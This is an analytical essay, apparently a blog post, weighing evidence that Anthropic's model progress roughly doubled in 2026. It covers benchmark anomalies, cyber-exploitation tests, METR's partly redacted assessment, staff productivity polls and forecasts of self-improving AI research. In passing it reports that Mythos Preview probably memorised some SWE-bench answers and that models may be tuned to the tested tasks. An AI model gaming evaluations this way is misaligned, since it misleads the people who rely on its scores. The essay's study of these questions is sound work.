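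The choice of benchmarks may also explain some of the difference. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while Epoch's depends more on maths at the top of the scale. He gives more weight to Anthropic's index because agentic coding matters most for speeding up AI research. But Anthropic may have trained its models harder for the kinds of tasks it tests internally.

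The most suspicious result is on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, where Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had found faults in about 82 of the problems, including tests that reject correct solutions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 problems and must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. *How good is Mythos?* says the model had probably memorised some answers. Anthropic says memorisation wasn't the main reason for the improvement. On the more reliable SWE-bench Pro, the model was about three months ahead, although Anthropic's checks found signs of possible memorisation there too.

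Chance may also have contributed. If Anthropic's models normally scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model 5.8 points above it is 2.9 standard deviations out, and chance alone would put about one model in 500 that far above the line. But Anthropic fitted its line to only eight models, too few to measure the scatter well, and the line could be slightly wrong. Todd considers an unusually large run, combined with a fluke or catching up, more plausible than the start of a faster trend.

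METR's time horizon couldn't settle the question because Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's existing tasks. Mythos Preview's appearance on METR's graph still alarmed many people, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded that people were reading too much into it.

Greenblatt thinks Mythos Preview represented about eight months of progress over Opus 4.6, including roughly two months that benchmarks didn't capture. He says he would have predicted five to nine months, so the result was close to what he expected. He hadn't written that prediction down and advises readers to discount it.

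### Conflicting results on cybersecurity

Anthropic's strongest claims concerned cybersecurity, but early outside tests found only a small improvement. *How good is Mythos?* pooled results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Microsoft and a public benchmark called CyberGym. Its median estimate put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much cheaper model released shortly afterwards, was 1.4 months ahead.

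One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, but Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt. Counting only completed attacks makes a moderate improvement look like a new ability, much as all-or-nothing scoring did in earlier studies of emergent abilities.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and got a very different result. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

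Epoch AI explains most of the disagreement. Some of the first tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Good models were also already close to the highest possible score on several of the benchmarks. Harder tests released later showed a larger gap. In AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, the April version succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed.

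The later estimate is better evidence about the model that Anthropic's partners used, because it includes newer tests and separates the two versions. But it mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws, so it can't show that AI in general was seven months ahead. GPT-5.5 was also above the trend, which would fit either a steeper trend in cybersecurity or two companies increasing their inputs at about the same time.

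Finding new flaws is a separate skill. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious software vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and the extra searching is an obvious possible explanation for part of the increase. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

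The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, could roughly compare Mythos Preview with several AI tools they had already used. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked much better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large improvement at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage at finding them is less clear.

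### A step or a loop

Anthropic later published charts of its internal coding work that show a much larger jump when Mythos Preview arrived than at any earlier point. One possible interpretation is a feedback loop in which faster coding helps the company build better AI, which then codes even faster.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different interpretation. Anthropic probably trained Mythos Preview with much more compute, which came from new data centres, and writing ten times as much code doesn't make data centres open any sooner. A larger model can therefore lift every chart from one plateau to another even if nothing the charts measure led to that model. The rise may still look gradual, because people take time to learn to use the new model and some charts show moving averages.

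One reply was that code and compute can partly replace each other. Better software has recently cut the compute needed for a given capability by roughly a factor of ten each year. If AI helps researchers find those savings, faster coding can act like extra compute. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so the effect could be small if experiments are the bottleneck. Anthropic gives the same reason for thinking a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

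A strong enough loop should keep widening the gap between new models and the old trend, whereas a step should not. An early result from cybersecurity looks more like a step. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. It scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Two months of results in one field are not enough to rule out a slow loop.

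A step could also last. If new chips make models of this size affordable from now on, Anthropic's later models could follow a trend line parallel to the old one but above it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post expects the next big increase in the size of models that chips can serve efficiently to come in 2028 or 2029, so another step of this kind may take a while.

### What Opus 4.7 could show

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the new model was less capable than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 AECI points above the old line, which Anthropic considered within the normal range.

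Opus 4.7 cost the same to use as Opus 4.6 and was probably much smaller than Mythos Preview. If size caused the jump, a smaller model should have landed near the old line whether or not Anthropic went on to build more large ones. Its result therefore doesn't establish whether Mythos Preview was a one-off or the start of a lasting increase in inputs.

Opus 4.7 also came out too soon to test for a feedback loop. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks by then, so it could have helped with only the last part of Opus 4.7's development.

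Opus 4.7 is a better test of whether Anthropic had found a method that improves models of every size. If it had, and Opus 4.7 used that method, the model should have scored about 5.8 points above the line. It scored 1.0 point above. With a scatter of 2 points, that result is about 16 times as likely if Opus 4.7 got no such gain as if it did. But Anthropic may have finished designing Opus 4.7 before the method was ready. If there was only an even chance that Opus 4.7 used the method, the factor falls from 16 to just under 2.

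Distillation would complicate this further. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on outputs from Mythos Preview, some of Opus 4.7's score came from the larger model's compute, and without it the score might have fallen below the old line. A fairer test would use another model about as large as Mythos Preview, built after Anthropic's researchers had worked with Mythos Preview for several months.

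## What an investigation inside Anthropic found

By October 2026, Anthropic's researchers had worked with Mythos Preview for months and the company had then trained several newer models, whose scores METR had seen. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined whether AI was speeding up research and development (R&D) at the company, and on 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report uses private records of compute, staffing and unreleased models, which outsiders judging a jump in capability almost never have.

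### How much faster

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of the data it received. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute by area, historical gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and surveys of each team. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

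The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The commenter dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart, gives the later rate as 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*. This implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, close to the 15.5 that Anthropic reported in April. Anthropic's models therefore gained about 14 points more in the year to October 2026 than the earlier trend predicted.

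An interval like this shows how precisely the scores determine the two slopes for a given choice of models, benchmarks and method. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

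Part of the measured acceleration comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

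These extra points add less information than the same number of independent points would. According to dprkay, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay suspects that each shares a pre-trained model with its public counterpart. If so, each pair is closer to one observation than two.

The slope also depends on the dates an analyst assigns to unreleased models. Suppose an analyst dates the newest model by the end of its training and the older ones by their release, which typically comes two months later. If all the models were dated the same way, the 29 points would have taken 14 months instead of 12, and the acceleration would be 1.6 instead of 1.9.

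### Why METR ruled out faster growth in compute

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster. Anthropic did use more compute, but it had always used more each year, and steady growth can't explain why capabilities began to improve faster.

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would, roughly estimated, have had to grow more than a hundredfold a year to produce the extra 14 points. Even at 19 points per tenfold increase, the highest of the Llama values, it would have had to grow about 26-fold a year. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures, and a change of that size would be obvious in them.

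METR's access let it settle a question that the public record had left open. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. If it had kept doubling every quarter and training had received its usual share, training compute would have grown 16-fold a year. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth would account for about 5 of the 14 extra points.

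Ruling out compute also makes the rest of the acceleration more surprising. If compute contributed 7 of the 15 points a year before October 2025 and still contributes 7, everything else must have gone from about 8 points a year to 22, more than two and a half times as much. In a text that the website uncutnews.ch republished in German, METR said it expected any large acceleration to need a notable increase in some other input, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute.

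### People, data and research advances

Hiring more researchers, buying better data or finding a single very good method may have started the acceleration at Anthropic, but they can't explain why it has lasted so long. That was METR's conclusion, according to Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

That argument is strongest for data. A better dataset normally raises the score of every later model by about the same amount, so it produces a one-time jump rather than a steeper trend. Hiring is harder to dismiss, because a laboratory that doubles its research staff keeps doing twice as much research each year until good ideas become harder to find. METR could check this directly because it had records of headcount and of which staff contributed to which advances, but readers can't.

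The length of the acceleration does not rule out a research advance either. Reasoning models brought a lasting rise in the pace of progress in 2024, and an unpublished method at Anthropic could have had the same effect in late 2025. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role then.

Part of the evidence that AI is the main cause today is that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One said they had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. The researchers said AI mostly helped people do research, though some saw early signs that it would soon make larger contributions by itself.

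Timing is weak evidence by itself, because several things at Anthropic were changing in late 2025. The interviews are better evidence, because a researcher who can name a discovery and explain how AI led to it is giving more than a general impression. But METR could check only some of these accounts, and the public can check almost none of them.

### What 80% of a doubling means

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR describes this estimate as substantially uncertain, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls it tentative. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the estimate from the public version.

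The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, the increase equals the old pace, so AI by itself would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. If we instead treat the causes as factors that multiply, AI's factor is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute a factor of about 1.15.

| Overall acceleration | AI alone, if causes add | AI alone, if causes multiply |
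|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 times | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The choice between adding and multiplying makes little difference unless the acceleration is very large. The uncertainty in METR's two judgements matters much more. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI causes barely half of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by about 15%.

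The 80% also applies to October 2026, not to the whole year since the line bent. In April, Anthropic concluded that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. That model was 5.8 points above the old line. If those points were still part of the 14-point surplus in October, AI could have contributed at most about 8 of the 14 points, or 58%.

Both percentages can be right only if the causes changed during the year. Either the other causes weakened as AI's contribution grew, or the total acceleration increased. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. A single straight line through the scores since October 2025 would average over such changes.

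### Why this is not yet a feedback loop

Excluding one explanation makes all the remaining ones more likely, and AI is only one of them. In an invented example, an observer gives a 40% probability to faster growth in compute, 24% to help from AI, 24% to new people, data or human-made methods, and 12% to a measurement fault. If exactly one of these is true, ruling out compute raises AI to 40%, the other research inputs to 40% and a measurement fault to 20%. The observer would need further evidence to prefer AI over the rest.

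METR claims to have such evidence. If it is right about the 80%, AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. A feedback loop also requires each better model to speed up research further, by enough to overcome diminishing returns. A company that gives its researchers a useful tool once can improve its models faster for years without its progress continuing to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives a rough test of the second half. By their central estimate, the research loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Even if that whole gain had come during the last year, it would be only about 9% a point when spread over 29 points. AI was already helping them a year earlier, so the true rise per point must be smaller.

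That result is between the lowest threshold in the earlier calculation, 7%, and the central one. The estimate assumes that AECI points equal ECI points and leaves out the extra compute bought with revenue from better models. So METR's findings are consistent with a loop that needs more people and chips every year to keep accelerating, and with one that could keep accelerating without those increases.

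METR found no significant limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis of these limits from the public version.

### A step instead of a steeper line

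The philosopher Toby Ord reads METR's chart differently, and Rodriguez considers his reading the strongest objection she has seen. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, the remaining line rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before. When dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one.

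To see how much a single step could explain, we subtract steps of different sizes from the year's 29 points. The last column compares the remainder with the old slope of 15.3 points a year.

| Size of the step | Points left for the rest of the year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| No step | 29.0 | 1.9 times |
| 4 points | 25.0 | 1.6 times |
| 5.8 points | 23.2 | 1.5 times |
| 7.6 points | 21.4 | 1.4 times |
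| 13.7 points | 15.3 | None |

This is arithmetic on the total gain, not a proper fit, but its results are close to both critics' figures. A step as large as Mythos Preview's measured surplus would explain somewhat less than half of the acceleration, so explaining all of it would require a step more than twice as large. dprkay also concludes that a jump alone doesn't fit the scores, but that a jump followed by a moderately steeper line does.

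Ord's reading and METR's finding about compute can both be right. Training compute can grow at its usual average rate over several years but do so unevenly, if a developer limits the size of its models for a while and then catches up. A jump in compute in the middle of a short record makes the fitted line steeper, even when the average growth of compute hasn't changed.

thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for a step at Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress otherwise. The unreleased models make that argument much harder, since they continue to pull away from the old line after the step.

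Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores aren't METR's main reason for believing in a doubling, and are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish. This is a good answer for someone who trusts METR's judgement, but it gives everyone else no way to decide between the two readings.

New scores could show which of the two lines is right. The lines agree in October 2026 and then separate by nearly 8 points a year, so by April 2027 the line 1.9 times as steep as the old one would be about 4 points above Ord's. One model might miss either forecast by that much, but several in a row are unlikely to.

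### Was Anthropic only catching up?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons, and they have opposite implications.

Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, or its old scores may have understated it. A doubling from a low starting rate is less impressive, since part of it would be recovery. For example, if Anthropic's normal rate before October 2025 had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the later rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as high.

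Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Those models' scores would then overstate their abilities, and adding them to the chart would hide some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR can't easily settle this with data from inside one company, because it would also need to know how the other companies trained their models.

Public scores give some support to both the acceleration and the catching up. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index in April and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a rate of 22 points a year. The record across all companies has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. This comparison begins with Mythos Preview, so the step at that model can't explain the faster rise. Anthropic was already slightly above the industry's trend in April, so catching up can't explain all of it either.

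But the April score is an outside estimate, and the two scores come from different editions of the index. If 3 of the 13 points came from the change of edition, the rise would be about 17 points a year. Rodriguez also mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test METR's result. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but found it convincing.

The 1.4 is more useful for forecasting the best model in the world, while the 1.9 is a better starting point for forecasting Anthropic's next model. Neither number is a comparison of the present with the years before reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when the industry's record scores started to rise nearly twice as fast.

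### Tasks that are easy to score

All these figures come from what METR calls well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a computer program or a language model can grade these tasks automatically. Much useful work has no clear right answer, and METR doesn't know whether AI is also improving twice as fast at that work. Anthropic's faster progress may be partly confined to easily checked tasks, which suit reinforcement learning.

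The index could also be too low. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are now so easy for its newest models that the scores barely distinguish one model from the next. METR observes that AI's scores on maths benchmarks haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A later METR study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

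### Evidence that only METR has seen

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had cut material, and indicate which findings depended on the removed material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. This implies that competitors could copy at least part of the cause. That part could be a training method, a way of organising AI agents or both,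 so his argument doesn't favour one explanation over another.

Outsiders can still learn something from METR's reaction. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If people who doubt a claim accept it after seeing private evidence, that evidence was probably fairly strong. METR also gave a wide range, acknowledged disagreement within the team and warned that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. An organisation trying to produce a dramatic result would have had little reason to include these caveats.

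The METR staff's agreement is indirect evidence, and it counts for much less than agreement among several independent teams would, because they all saw the same data, supplied by Anthropic, and worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers. Outsiders face a worse problem here than they did with Anthropic's list of causes for Mythos Preview, because they can't see most of this one.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which could give it reasons to appear fast to investors and careful to regulators.

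### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year, and Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time it reaches that threshold. In its August risk report, the company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

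METR's own estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. That difference matters for policy because the threshold is exactly 2, but it means very little as a measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

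The figures in Anthropic's system cards are lower. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 in September, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. These and METR's 1.9 are better read as three measurements of roughly the same acceleration than as a rising trend within two months, because the 1.5 is only a lower limit and METR's figure includes additional models.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate report with Anthropic's analysis. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in its share-sale filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The filing shows that Anthropic no longer disputes a doubling, but forecasts about models that don't yet exist are weaker evidence than scores.

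### What staff say about their own productivity

The most dramatic number in METR's assessment comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. In October, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They had estimated about six times for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, four times for Mythos Preview and two times for Opus 4.6.

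METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People had put little effort into them, and faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI made a researcher 12 times faster at tasks that fill 55% of the working week and had no effect on the rest, the researcher would finish the week's work only about twice as fast. Someone answering a quick poll may be thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most.

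Redwood Research proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI assistance but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Probably few of the people who claim to be 12 times as productive have made that comparison.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) raised similar objections to an earlier survey. It criticised the small sample, the wording, the coarse answer options and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had used the survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey barely supported it. The same weaknesses apply when a survey is used to show that AI helps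 a great deal.

One reason for METR's caution is its own trial with 16 experienced software developers in early 2025. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how the developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

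The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. If Anthropic's employees made the same proportional error, correcting for it alone would lower their twelvefold gain to about eightfold, not to around twofold. But the trial shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, and errors may be much larger when people supervise several AI agents at once.

The trial used much weaker models, and METR later tried to update it. METR (2026) thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part and which tasks they submitted. It also couldn't reliably measure the time spent by people who ran several agents at once, so it treats the new data as very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

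Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but has others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, tried to convert the figure into research output. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) found a more than twofold gain for individual researchers in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI may well write less concise code than people do.

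Even with a reliable figure for productivity, there would still be a large disagreement about its effect on progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress takes about a 40-fold gain in productivity, while Redwood Research guessed fivefold. The next table extends both estimates to other gains, assuming that the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity.

| True gain in productivity | Pace by Anthropic's estimate | Pace by Redwood Research's estimate |
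|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

If Redwood Research is right, a fourfold gain would lead to METR's estimate for AI alone, 1.7 to 1.8 times. By Anthropic's estimate, even a twelvefold gain would fall slightly short of that. The survey answers therefore fit METR's conclusion, but they would also have fit a much smaller or larger acceleration.

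### How forecasters reacted

Forecasters have compared METR's result with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The scenario places a similar doubling in early 2027, so by that measure progress is a few months ahead of it. This conclusion depends on METR's central estimate, because an acceleration of 1.3 or 1.4 would not yet match the scenario.

Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and that METR's findings make superintelligence within one or two years seem much more likely. His old range barely overlaps METR's, so a big revision makes sense if he trusts the assessment. But his new forecast also assumes that the acceleration will keep growing, which METR considers a significant risk but has not measured.
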